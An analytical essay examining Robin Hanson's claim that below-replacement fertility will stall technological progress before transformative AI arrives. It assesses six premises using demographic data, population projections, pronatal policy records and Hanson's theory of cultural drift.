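# Falling fertility, cultural drift and the future of technological progress

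## The argument and its premises

In most of the world, people now have too few children to replace themselves. If that continues, world population will peak this century and then shrink. Some economists expect technological progress to falter as a result, because a smaller population will produce fewer new ideas. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, holds the strongest version of this view. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts several centuries of economic decline with almost no innovation, starting about forty years after he wrote. Human-level artificial intelligence might not exist by then, and a world that had stopped inventing would not build it.

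Hanson's argument draws on two bodies of work by other people, who claim much less than he does. The growth theory comes from Charles Jones of Stanford. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) studied what happens when population falls for ever in the standard models where growth comes from new ideas. In these models, living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones offered this as a possibility and wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* cites that line against Hanson.

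The demography draws most on the work of Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote the 2025 book *After the Spike*. Spears told Oppenheimer (2025), in *Making the Case for People*, that global depopulation is at least as likely as any other future. The two also worry about the very long run. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) points out that a small population could go extinct from a threat that a larger one would survive. But they hope that the world's population will eventually settle at a stable size, and they do not predict centuries without invention.

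In Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson expects population to fall first, then the economy, then the rate of innovation. He expects liberal values to decline last, because he thinks countries adopted them largely to keep up with successful liberal rivals. Eventually, he expects insular high-fertility groups such as the Amish to grow large enough to repopulate the world according to their own values.

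### How Hanson came to this view

He used to expect nearly the opposite. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by emulations, software copies of human brains. On the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show*, he guessed that such an economy would double about every month. He also made fun of science fiction set centuries ahead with technology barely better than today's. "I now see that the joke is on me," he wrote in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*.

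He told Nothing Human that more than a decade earlier he had noticed that fertility looked important and neglected, written a post about it and moved on. Growth theory brought him back to the subject about four years before the interview. He reasoned that if standard growth models imply that innovation stops when population declines, then fertility matters enormously. When he asked why fertility was falling, he found roughly half a dozen cultural trends all pushing it down. That seemed too many for coincidence, so he looked for a fault in the process that shapes cultures. In *How Fix Cultural Drift?* he recalls spending five months on fertility, for which he could see workable remedies, before he settled on a deeper cause that looked much harder to fix.

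Hanson was already alarmed about innovation before he had any theory of culture, so rejecting that theory leaves most of his alarm unanswered. He still expects the AI and starships he used to describe, but only after a long delay.

### The six premises

Hanson's posts run the steps of the argument together. Taken apart, there are six.

1. World fertility will stay below replacement.
2. The cause is a cultural change that nothing now corrects.
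3. Fewer people means fewer new ideas.
4. No other source of ideas makes up the loss.
5. The resulting slowdown damages or destabilises societies.
6. This happens before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by doing most research work.

The premises are not equally secure. Premise 1 has the most data behind it. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) conclude that low fertility is likely to persist over a long horizon, though they acknowledge that future birth rates are uncertain.

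Premise 2 claims that fertility is falling because of a broadly cultural change and that nothing will correct that change. Several economists would accept the first claim. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that short-term changes in incomes and prices cannot explain the decline and points instead to adults giving parenthood a smaller place in their lives. The second claim is Hanson's own. He calls the process cultural drift, in which shared norms change and selection between societies no longer weeds out the harmful changes. Spears is more cautious about causes and told Oppenheimer that he doubts any existing theory fits all the facts.

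Economists disagree most directly about premise 3. Jones builds it into his models, in which more people means more researchers and so more ideas. Yet in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found faster productivity growth in countries and industries with lower birth rates. They attribute this to firms using labour-saving technology in response to a shortage of young workers. The interviewer at Nothing Human thinks the step from population to innovation is the weakest part of Hanson's case.

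On premise 4, Jones rejects education, the obvious way to make up the loss. He told Stanford's business school that if the number of people is heading for zero, one highly educated person can hardly stand in for a billion. Cold Takes' *Past and future of economic growth paper* lists two other ways to get more researchers: lower the barriers that keep talented people out of research, or automate the work. The second is AI, so premises 4 and 6 overlap. It is clearest to read premise 4 as covering every substitute except AI, which falls under premise 6.

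Hanson models premise 5 on the fall of the Roman Empire. For premise 6, he allowed only "off chances" in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* that human-level AI would come first. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he estimates that there are 50 to 100 years' worth of further progress, at the familiar pace, in which to build it.

### Fertility, replacement and momentum

The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate recorded for women of that age in a single year. To calculate the TFR for 2025, demographers add up that year's birth rates for women aged 20, 21 and every other childbearing age. The TFR doesn't describe any actual woman's life, because a woman passes through those ages over decades.

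The replacement rate is the fertility that keeps a population constant without migration. It is about 2.1 children per woman where mortality is low: two to replace the parents, plus a little because some children die before having their own and slightly more boys than girls are born. Replacement is higher where more children die, which helps to reconcile two statements about world fertility. The Population Reference Bureau's *Beyond the Headlines* puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.2, above the usual threshold. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), write that humanity is probably below replacement already.

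The TFR measures period fertility, which describes one calendar year, while cohort fertility counts the children that women born in a given year actually had. Economist Writing Every Day's *The US Has One of the Highest Fertility Rates Among Peer Countries* (2026) explains that the two measures diverge when women change the timing of births. Suppose every woman has exactly two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year each year. The same births are then spread over more calendar time, so the TFR is 1.8 for as long as the delay continues, even though women still have two children each. A baby bonus can have the opposite effect, raising the annual figures by persuading couples to have a planned child sooner. Geruso and Spears warn that pronatal policies can raise these figures without much changing the number of children women have over their lifetimes.

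Cohort fertility is therefore the better test of premise 1, because it determines how large one generation is relative to the last. Its drawback is that nobody will know the final figure for women born in 2000 until the 2040s.

Low fertility also takes time to shrink a population. When fertility drops below replacement, the large generations born earlier are still young and having children, so births outnumber deaths for decades. Demographers call this population momentum. It is why world population is still growing, and why the date of the peak is uncertain. The United Nations projects a peak in the 2080s. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson to expect it in about thirty years, and Hanson assumes much the same. Their disagreement with the UN matters for premise 6, because a later peak would give AI researchers decades more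 before the decline begins. Momentum also works in reverse. After a long decline most people are old, so the population would keep shrinking for a while even if fertility returned to replacement.

### How fast a population halves

Once momentum is spent, the arithmetic is simple. With fertility constant and no migration, each generation is TFR/2.1 times the size of the one before. After n generations the population is (TFR/2.1)ⁿ of what it was. Setting that equal to one half, solving for n and multiplying by G, the length of a generation in years, gives the halving time:

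H = G × ln 2 / ln(2.1/TFR)

A reasonable value for G is 30 years, about the average age of mothers at childbirth in rich countries. A TFR of 1.05 is half of replacement, so the population halves in one generation. At a TFR of 1.48, the ratio 2.1/1.48 is 1.42, its natural logarithm is 0.35, and H is 30 × 0.693/0.35, or about 60 years.

| TFR | Halving time with G = 30 |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 426 years |
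| 1.8 (Texas) | 135 years |
| 1.6 (United States) | 76 years |
| 1.48 | 59 years |
| 1.05 | 30 years |
| 0.7 (South Korea) | 19 years |

Spears gave Oppenheimer the figures for the three places. Small differences in fertility just below replacement greatly change how fast a population shrinks. At 2.0 births per woman, the world's population would take more than four centuries to halve, while at 1.6 it would take less than one century. So "below replacement" in premise 1 covers anything from a gentle decline to a collapse, and which of these happens makes a large difference to the argument.

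Hanson uses the same reasoning in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, but makes one error. He gives a halving time of 120 years for a TFR of 1.68, but the formula gives 93, so the population in his mildest scenario would halve sooner than he says. His figure would be right if replacement fertility were 2.0, but his other two examples assume 2.1.

Economists tend to express population decline as an annual rate. In Jones's main numerical example, population falls by 1 per cent a year, which corresponds to a TFR of about 1.56 if generations are 30 years long. That is close to the current American figure, so the example is not extreme.

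### Slowdown, stagnation and regress

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson argues that if the world economy falls to some percentage of its peak, innovation will run at no more than that percentage of its peak rate. From this he concludes that innovation "grinds to a halt". A reader objected in the comments that this does not follow, because having fewer people would slow innovation but not stop it.

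The reader is right about any particular year, but Hanson's answer, which he added to the post later, concerns the cumulative total. In an economy that shrinks exponentially, each period adds a smaller fraction to everything done before, and that fraction tends to zero. If a population halves every 60 years forever, all the years of human life after the peak add up to only about 87 years at peak population. If ideas arrive in proportion to people, the number of future ideas is finite too, and technology approaches a ceiling.

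Slowdown, stagnation and regress are different outcomes for technological progress. In a slowdown, progress continues at a lower rate. In stagnation, it stops or gets so close to a ceiling that any further gains are too small to matter. In regress, societies lose technology they once had.

Whether the world faces a slowdown or stagnation depends on whether population ever levels off. Jones distinguishes sharply between a low population and a shrinking one. In his models, where everyone has some chance of producing ideas, a constant population keeps raising living standards without limit, even if ever more slowly. If the world's population fell to two billion and stayed there, growth would slow but continue, and living standards would stagnate only if population kept falling.

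These models do not produce technological regress, because Jones's equations assume that knowledge is never lost. Jones does mention a historical case, taken from the economist Michael Kremer, in which the people of Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years. Kremer thought such episodes mattered little for the world as a whole. Hanson has a different argument for regress. He told Nothing Human that some production processes are profitable only at large scale, and that when production shrinks, the people who knew how to run them lose the skill. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about how societies store know-how, and it needs its own evidence.

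When Hanson writes of economic decline, he means a fall in total output, which can happen while output per person rises. If income per person grows by 1 per cent a year while population falls by 1 per cent, total output stays about the same and the average person gets richer. Jones's ceiling applies to income per person, which never falls in his models, so the last generations are the richest in history even as the population dwindles. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, finds that low fertility will probably do only slight harm to American living standards, and that a return to replacement fertility would lower them for several decades because there would be more children to support. A shrinking economy therefore doesn't necessarily make people poorer. To show that it would cause hardship, Hanson needs a further premise, such as the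 burden of supporting more retired people or a gloomier public mood that breeds conflict.

### Which conclusion needs which premises

The case for a slowdown depends on premises 1, 3 and 4: fertility stays low, fewer people have fewer ideas, and nothing else makes up for the lost ideas. It doesn't depend on any claim about culture or social stability. The case for stagnation depends on the same three premises, but premise 1 has to be much stronger, because fertility must stay below replacement more or less indefinitely. A century of low birth rates followed by a recovery would not be enough to cause stagnation.

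The argument needs premise 5 only to show that a slowdown would be a disaster as well as a disappointment. Such a disaster could also slow progress further, because a society in turmoil would probably do less research, but the basic argument does not rely on this.

The claim that AI may never arrive depends on premises 1, 3, 4 and 6. It also depends on stagnation, which is easy to miss when repeating the claim. If progress merely slowed, researchers would still reach transformative AI eventually, perhaps generations late. It would never arrive only if progress stopped before reaching it. Even Hanson does not quite claim this, since he expects high-fertility groups to rebuild a large economy eventually and innovation to restart with it. If premise 6 is false, stagnation would no longer follow from a falling population either, because AI that does most research work would be a new source of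 ideas that does not depend on births.

None of these conclusions strictly requires premise 2, because low fertility means fewer people whatever its cause. The cause mainly affects whether anyone can reverse the trend. If parents were simply short of money, governments could pay them, and Hanson thinks large enough payments would work. But he doubts that elites would accept the consequences, which in his view include less schooling, earlier marriage and setbacks for gender equality. If he is right about that, there is more reason to believe premise 1 than the birth statistics alone provide.

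## How low fertility has fallen and whether it will stay low

About two-thirds of the world's people live in countries where the birth rate is below two children per two adults, according to Geruso and Spears. East Asia has the lowest rates. South Korea's total fertility rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, as Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here*. It has since risen for two years, but only to about 0.8, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Singapore's rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, its lowest on record. Fernández-Villaverde puts China's rate slightly above 1 in Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust with Jesús Fernández-Villaverde*.

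Latin America surprises him most. He told Thompson that in 2001, when Colombian women were having nearly three children each, he would have guessed that fertility there would be 1.7 or 1.8 in 2026. The actual figure is 1.1. Quoting from memory, he said Guatemala's fertility fell from 3.9 to below 2 in about twenty years. The United States, at 1.57, now has higher fertility than Mexico, Brazil or Colombia.

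India's fertility rate is just under 2 and still falling. The replacement rate varies considerably within India because mortality does. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, cite estimated replacement rates for the 2010s of 2.39 in Uttar Pradesh and 2.09 in richer Kerala.

Sub-Saharan Africa is the main exception to low fertility. PRB puts the average for all of Africa at 4.1 children per woman, with national rates from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad. Nigeria's rate is still above four, and its population may grow by 76 per cent by 2050, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. By 2100, sub-Saharan Africa will probably account for more than half of the world's births.

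### When world population will peak

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition, gives an 80 per cent probability that world population will peak this century. A decade earlier, UN demographers put the probability at around 30 per cent.

IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington publish rival projections to the UN's. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) compares the fertility assumptions of both institutions with the UN's. In the table, the dates for IIASA come from its own *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), those for IHME from The Week (2024), and those for the UN and for the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick from Aris. The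 two economists made their forecast in "Terra Incognita", an August 2026 paper on a shrinking world, and Marginal Revolution quoted its abstract.

| Forecaster | World TFR around 2100 | Peak year | Population at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 1.8 | mid-2080s | 10.3 billion |
| IIASA | 1.7 | about 2080 | about 10 billion |
| IHME | 1.59 | 2061 | 9.5 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | – | about 2056 | about 9 billion |

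Even the UN, which projects the highest fertility, expects the world to be well below replacement in 2100. Premise 1 is therefore close to a consensus for this century, though forecasters disagree about how soon and how far fertility will fall. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that his projection matches the UN's low-fertility scenario. Hanson's timetable fits the two earlier peaks much better than it fits the UN's later one.

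### Whether the UN overestimates births

Part of the disagreement is about how many births there have already been. In his Spectator article, Fernández-Villaverde argued that the UN's estimate of 2.25 births per woman worldwide in 2023 was too high, and that the usual replacement threshold of 2.1 was too low for the world as a whole.

He calculates replacement fertility by dividing the number of children it takes to produce one girl by the chance that a girl survives to her reproductive years. In Britain 1.06 boys are born for every girl, so one girl takes 2.06 children. About 98 per cent of girls survive, and 2.06/0.98 is 2.10. For the world he uses 2.08 children per girl, because some countries have more sex-selective abortion, and a survival rate of 94 per cent, which gives 2.21. He then lowers the UN's birth figures for countries whose own records show fewer births. This gives a world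 total fertility rate of 2.18, just under the 2.21 he calculates for replacement.

UN figures for births have been far too high in some countries. The UN estimated 705,000 births in Colombia, where the national statistical agency counted 510,000. Thompson reports that UN demographers had predicted 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, and the country had 230,000. In "Terra Incognita", Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick compare recent data from 37 countries with the UN's projections and find about 1.65 million fewer births than projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. Other economists describe the UN's downward revisions as "sizable" in *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026).

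This is good evidence that the UN has overestimated births in countries that count them well. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because the countries that will have the most births have some of the poorest records. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that the UN overestimates births in parts of Africa too, but nobody has the birth registers needed to check. They also warn against making much of the year in which world fertility fell below replacement. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that fertility is a few hundredths of a child below replacement, and that the error in the data can be larger than this gap.

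### Many national declines at once

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also asked whether one worldwide force is pushing fertility down. They fitted a single-factor model to data from 236 countries since 1950. A model of this kind splits each country's fertility into a part that moves with the rest of the world and a part of its own. In its simplest form, fertility in country i in year t is

fᵢₜ = λᵢFₜ + uᵢₜ

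where F is a single curve common to all countries, λᵢ is how strongly country i follows that curve, and uᵢₜ is everything particular to the country.

A paper whose abstract the economist Tyler Cowen posted at Marginal Revolution found that the component shared across countries peaked in 1978 and that country-specific trends drive the decline in fertility today. Of these trends, 219 are negative and none is levelling off. The 1978 peak made Cowen think of birth control, which reached different countries at different times.

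As his remark suggests, 219 countries could each have a downward trend and still share a cause that reached them at different times. In a model with only one common curve, that cause would appear as 219 national trends. So the result doesn't rule out a shared cause, but it makes it hard to attribute the decline to a single event that affected every country at once.

The recent falls are also steepest in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women, a pattern that most familiar explanations don't fit. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, and concluded that none of them accounts for it. *New Paper* (Sawyer, 2026) reproduces their verdict on three other popular explanations. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it. Higher house prices make owners richer as well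 as renters poorer, so they could raise or lower fertility. They accept the third explanation, changing preferences and social norms, "more by elimination than by conviction".

Their own conjecture is that "modernity itself" explains low fertility. They suggest that a society of large organisations and formal credentials makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. Women's position outside the home has also changed faster than men's position inside it. They call the idea speculative, and so far it is closer to a description of places with low fertility than to a tested cause.

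Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in people's decisions have large effects on average fertility. If 10 of 100 women have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three, the average is 1.8. If half of the women had one fewer child, the average would fall to 1.3, and the population would halve in about 43 years instead of more than a century.

Also, "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". When workers are scarce, wages rise and draw more people into work. When a society has too few children, no comparable price rises to reward parents for having more. Cheaper housing in a shrinking country might raise fertility a little, but there is no reason for that effect to stop at exactly the point where the population stabilises. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that in the coming decades the total fertility rate will be near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2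 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. They expect only very religious societies to sustain 1.8.

### What happened after cohort fertility fell

A low TFR might only mean that women are having their children later, so Geruso and Spears rely on completed cohorts. They use the Human Fertility Database, which collects birth records from countries with reliable registration. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) quotes their main finding that cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 at some point in 24 countries, and that no later cohort in any of those countries has averaged as many as 2.1 children per woman.

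In the United States, lifetime fertility rose from just below replacement to just above it. American women born in 1958 had 1.99 children on average, and those born in 1978 had 2.20. This comes close to being a counterexample to the rule that Geruso and Spears found, but the rule is about countries where fertility fell somewhat further. With a low point of 1.99, the United States never entered that group of 24. The American case is still a reason not to treat every dip below 2.1 as permanent.

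They also worked out how much of the decline comes from women having no children and how much from mothers having fewer. A cohort's fertility is the share of women who become mothers, p, multiplied by the average number of children per mother, m. Between an earlier cohort A and a later cohort B, the part of the fall due to childlessness is

(p_A − p_B) × (m_A + m_B)/2

and smaller families account for the rest. Japan shows how this works. Among Japanese women born in 1959, 84.8 per cent became mothers and had 2.21 children each. Among those born in 1979, 72.7 per cent became mothers and had 2.03 each. Childlessness therefore explains 0.121 × 2.12, or 0.26, of a total fall of 0.39 births, which is about two-thirds. In Ireland over nearly the same years it explains only about a ninth, because Irish mothers went from 2.87 children to 2.38 while childlessness hardly changed.

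Ireland is nearer the average. In *Childless or Child-fewer?*, Geruso and Spears compared the latest cohorts with those born twenty years earlier and found a mean fall of 0.25 births. Childlessness explains 0.09 of that fall, or 38 per cent. Their journal article gives almost the same share. In India, childlessness explains only 6 per cent of the gap between the districts with the lowest and the highest fertility.

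In 12 of the 31 countries with recent data, mothers averaged fewer than 2.1 children. Even if every woman in those countries became a mother and had a family of the usual size, the population would eventually shrink. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to reverse the decline, because the problem isn't only that some people never find a partner or start a family, which is the focus of much public discussion.

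### What pronatal policies have achieved

Governments have tried to raise birth rates by many means, including coercion. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception practically unobtainable. According to Geruso and Spears, the annual rate rose briefly, but the number of children women had over their lifetimes did not change. China loosened its birth limits in 2016, letting all couples have two children. Fernández-Villaverde notes that its total fertility rate rose from 1.57 in 2015 to 1.7 in 2016, but had fallen to 1.55 by 2018. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, after a decade in which its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87.

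Policy has been far better at lowering fertility than at raising it. In the 1970s China ran a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, backed by severe penalties. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* describes a study by Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues, who used differences in when provinces adopted the campaign to isolate its effect. The campaign cut the TFR by almost one birth per woman, mostly by reducing lifetime births rather than delaying them. No government has achieved a comparable increase. Geruso and Spears conclude that no society in history has used policy to restore fertility to replacement and keep it there.

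Past failures show that policies of the usual size do not bring fertility back to 2.1 children per woman. Fernández-Villaverde points out that raising a child is an eighteen-year commitment, so a few more months of parental leave help only marginally. The failures are much weaker evidence against very large payments, which Hanson thinks would work and which no country has made.

### The case for a rebound

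Demographers once had good reasons to expect a recovery. Fertility fell below 1.3 in much of southern, central and eastern Europe during the 1990s, but rose again in most of these countries over the following decade. Much of the fall had come from women postponing births, and annual rates recovered when the postponement slowed. In *New Cohort Fertility Forecasts for the Developed World*, Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng estimated that women born in 1975 in 37 developed countries would have an average of 1.8 children over their lifetimes. They argued that the fall in annual rates was largely an artefact of later childbearing.

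In "Advances in development reverse fertility declines", published in *Nature* in 2009, Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari compared fertility with the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. Fertility fell as countries developed, but at the very highest levels of development it seemed to rise again. If that were right, it would cast doubt on premise 1, because development might eventually raise fertility throughout the world. But other researchers soon questioned whether the reversal still appeared after a change in how the UN calculates the index. Fertility in the countries at the top of the index did not go on to recover, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick now think northern Europe will do well to stay at 1.5 children per woman.

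The UN's projections still assume a recovery. Once a country's long fall from high fertility is over, the UN's model moves its rate towards a long-run level, closing part of the remaining gap in each period. The modellers first estimated this phase from 21 countries where fertility had risen, 19 of them in Europe. The UN assumes that fertility in countries whose populations have already peaked will rise back to an average of 1.4 by 2100. According to Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, the reasoning behind such a rebound is that gender equality and opportunities for young families will keep improving. Pielke also reports that Fernández-Villaverde, who cites South Korea among his examples, thinks the assumption "does not make a lot of sense". Even a rebound to 1.4 would leave fertility far below replacement, so it would slow population decline but not end it.

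Ciganda, Myrskylä and colleagues have since tested how well recoveries last. They identified 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them, it later rose by at least 0.2. But 32 of those 40 have dropped below 1.5 again, and more than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006.

The team then trained a small neural network on past fertility figures alone and tested how well it would have forecast the fifteen years after 1995, 2000 and 2006. Overall it was about as accurate as the UN's model. It did better for places that started below 1.5 births per woman, because the UN's forecasts for them were too high by an average of 0.08. In the historical data, fertility tended to rise a little where it started below about 1.5 and to fall where it started higher. The UN's model puts that turning point at about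 1.66.

Some evidence suggests that fertility rebounds from the lowest levels, but towards 1.5 births per woman rather than the replacement level of 2.1. At 1.5, a population halves in about 62 years. Of 130 countries and territories, 44 were below 1.5 in 2023. By 2038 there would be 58 in the network's forecast and 42 in the UN's. The network's forecast also has fewer places below 1.3 than today, so very low fertility would become more common but not much lower.

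In these tests, both the network and the UN's model forecast that fertility would rise in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, where it was already below 1.2 births per woman in 2006. It fell further in all four. Where fertility began at or above replacement, the models' forecasts were about 0.1 births per woman too low. This is a reason to be less confident that population will peak in the 2050s, since the date depends heavily on African countries where fertility is still that high.

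Today's young women may simply be postponing births again, and some demographers think too many people assume otherwise. In Live Science's *Dangers of falling birth rates in the US have been 'dramatically overstated'*, a group of them argue that the TFR misleads people about lifetime childbearing and that population decline is not inevitable. The American cohort born in 1978 supports them, but later cohorts look different. Researchers at the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College compared American women by age and year of birth. Younger cohorts were so far behind that the researchers find it hard to imagine these women catching up, particularly as the chance of pregnancy falls with age.

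If people want more children than they have, cheaper homes or better childcare might raise fertility, but people's wishes are changing too. In *Falling Fertility*, Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026) found that the largest contribution to a fall in the number of children people intend to have came from the growing share who do not think that men or women need children for a fulfilled life. In China, Thompson reports, the share of young women who said they had no desire for children rose from about 5 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2023. The Argument's *The New York Times is wrong about the birth rate* describes a similar hesitation in polls of young women and warns against assuming that they will change their minds. Intentions can recover, but the gap between the number of children people want and the number they have is a poor reason to expect that.

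Some people who expect fertility to stay low don't dread it. The demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois expect low fertility to persist, and they argue that it may bring economic benefits in a letter to *Nature Human Behaviour* described by Nater (2026) in *Experts*. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, also doubts that fertility will return to replacement level and doesn't think it should.

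### How far ahead the evidence reaches

Hanson's pause lasts for centuries, long enough for small differences in fertility to compound into large differences in population. In Fernández-Villaverde's comparison, a population with a TFR of 1.56 falls to about 40 per cent of its original size after a hundred years, while one with a TFR of 0.75 falls to about 3.5 per cent. Assuming 30-year generations, the halving formula gives nearly the same answers, 37 and 3 per cent.

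He also told Thompson that Thailand, with 63 million people and a TFR of 0.8, would have about two million after 200 years without immigration. He seems to have understated the decline by mistake. At a constant TFR of 0.8, the formula gives two million people after little more than a century and about 100,000 after two centuries. Allowing for momentum would still leave the 200-year figure far below two million. He called his own projection a "crazy forecast" and expects governments or the mix of families to change long before then.

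IIASA's projections to 2300 show how quickly uncertainty about future population grows. Samir KC, the demographer who made them, assumes in his central scenario that fertility everywhere converges on 1.75 children per woman. This gives a world population of 4.2 billion in 2300, 58 per cent below its level in 2100. His four scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people in 2300. The largest projected population is 1.6 times the smallest in 2100 and 16 times the smallest in 2300.

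The historical record is also short. Geruso and Spears's *Childless or Child-fewer?* covers cohorts born between 1935 and 1979 in two dozen similar countries, most of them in Europe. These data are a fair guide to the next few decades but weak evidence about the year 2300. The largest exception to the long decline, the baby boom after the Second World War, came from circumstances that are unlikely to recur, but it was a large and sustained rise in fertility in countries that were already modern.

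Premise 1 is therefore well enough supported to predict a slowdown, but it is unproven over the much longer period that stagnation requires. The timing of any recovery in fertility would matter as much as whether one happened. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) modelled futures in which fertility stays low and others in which it returns to replacement. They found that with a TFR of 1.6, each century of delay in returning to replacement cuts the size at which the population settles by about 60 per cent. A return in the 2200s could still leave a billion people or more, which in Jones's models would mean a slowdown rather than stagnation.

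## Cultural drift as the cause of low fertility

How long fertility stays low depends partly on why it fell. Hanson argues that cultures have always made mistakes, and that fertility fell because humanity lost the process that used to correct them. He published this argument in April 2024 in the essay "Beware Cultural Drift" in the magazine *Quillette*, and discussed it that month on The Jim Rutt Show. His most compact version is *Our Big Oops*, a later post on Overcoming Bias.

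Hanson starts from cultural evolution, the idea that people owe their success as a species mainly to copying each other. Groups with useful habits prospered, and other groups copied them or lost ground to them, often without anyone knowing why the habits worked. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a similar account of the morals that support markets. In *More Fatal Conceits*, Hanson complains that Hayek never explained why those morals should be in more danger now than before, and offers cultural drift as the reason.

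Individuals can easily test some habits. A fisherman can try a new net, and if he catches more, his neighbours will copy him. Norms are harder to test this way, because one couple can't change the age at which their society thinks it respectable to marry, or the years of schooling that employers expect. People within a society mostly share such norms, so selection can act on them only when whole societies compete and those with harmful norms shrink, fail or are displaced by others.

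Hanson thinks this worked tolerably well three hundred years ago. Four conditions have changed since then.

| Condition | Three centuries ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures under one world elite culture |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and disease | Cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in circumstances | Population doubled in about a thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
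| Change in norms | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who change norms |

He compares the process to driving. A car stays on the road if the driver reacts quickly enough for its speed and for the bends ahead. Hanson gives no equation, but a simple one from the study of evolution in changing environments makes the idea precise. Let L be the gap between a society's norm and the norm that would best keep its numbers up. Each generation, new circumstances widen the gap by v, the norm's own movement widens it by d, and selection closes a fraction s of it. The next generation's gap is (1 − s)L + v + d, which stops growing when

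L = (v + d)/s

If selection closes a fifth of the gap each generation, the gap settles at five times one generation's movement. If that movement doubles and selection closes only a fiftieth, the gap becomes twenty times as wide. Variety among societies affects s, the share of the gap that selection closes, because selection has nothing to choose between when all societies are alike. So norms can go badly wrong even while selection continues. Hanson's own definition, which a reader quotes on Overcoming Bias, also compares selection with drift: "selection becoming much weaker relative to internal drift".

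In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, low fertility is the clearest symptom of cultural drift. The paper argues that healthy species don't shrink in times of plenty, peace and health, and that humanity is about to shrink in such a time.

### Species and companies

Hanson compares the merging of the world's peasant cultures to merging thousands of species into one. Some traits vary easily among the members of a species, while others define the species and change mainly when one species replaces another. He thinks these defining traits improve faster when there are many small species. The biology is contested, since most biologists attribute adaptation mainly to selection among individuals. But his point about norms doesn't depend on it, because when everyone follows the same norm, nobody can compare it with an alternative.

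Hanson puts more weight on companies, because there are many of them and good records of how long they last. About 100,000 American firms have more than 100 employees. He told Rutt that most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones rather than from firms getting better. Corporate cultures tend to decay even though managers can dismiss almost anyone and stand to make a fortune by stopping the decay. Rutt, who had run two corporate turnarounds, guessed that about a third of turnarounds succeed. In one of his own, only 10 of the original 110 employees were left after a year, yet the people who came later still showed traces of the old culture. If executives with that much power can't keep a small culture steady, Hanson doubts that anyone is keeping the whole world's culture steady.

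But regression to the mean could also explain why successful companies decline. Most new firms fail, so those that survive ten years had unusually good cultures or unusual luck, and neither is likely to last. Hanson accepts this and applies it to civilisations too, writing on Overcoming Bias of a "regression to the mean" after a culture gets luckily good. But this would only turn an exceptional society into an ordinary one, and ordinary societies had large families for nearly all of history. The company analogy makes it plausible that good norms decay, but gives no reason to expect fertility of 1.1.

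### Why markets and science leave norms alone

Competition has not weakened everywhere. Phone makers compete on price, weight and battery life, and phones get better. In *Macro Cultural Debt*, Hanson uses "system" for areas like this, where organisations pursue a few numbers that anyone can check. He contrasts them with "soul" areas, such as friendship, love, parenting, art and voting, where people choose by feel and look down on anyone who does otherwise.

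He illustrates this with an imaginary "style agent" that buys a share of your future income and a large say in where you live, how you dress and what hobbies you take up. The agent would probably raise your earnings, but you would look ridiculous once people found out, which he thinks is why no such firm exists. He says that around 1900, artists and intellectuals stopped trying to adjust old norms to new technology and began to seek change for its own sake. Technology kept improving, and norms changed just as fast, but nothing tested the new norms the way new technology is tested.

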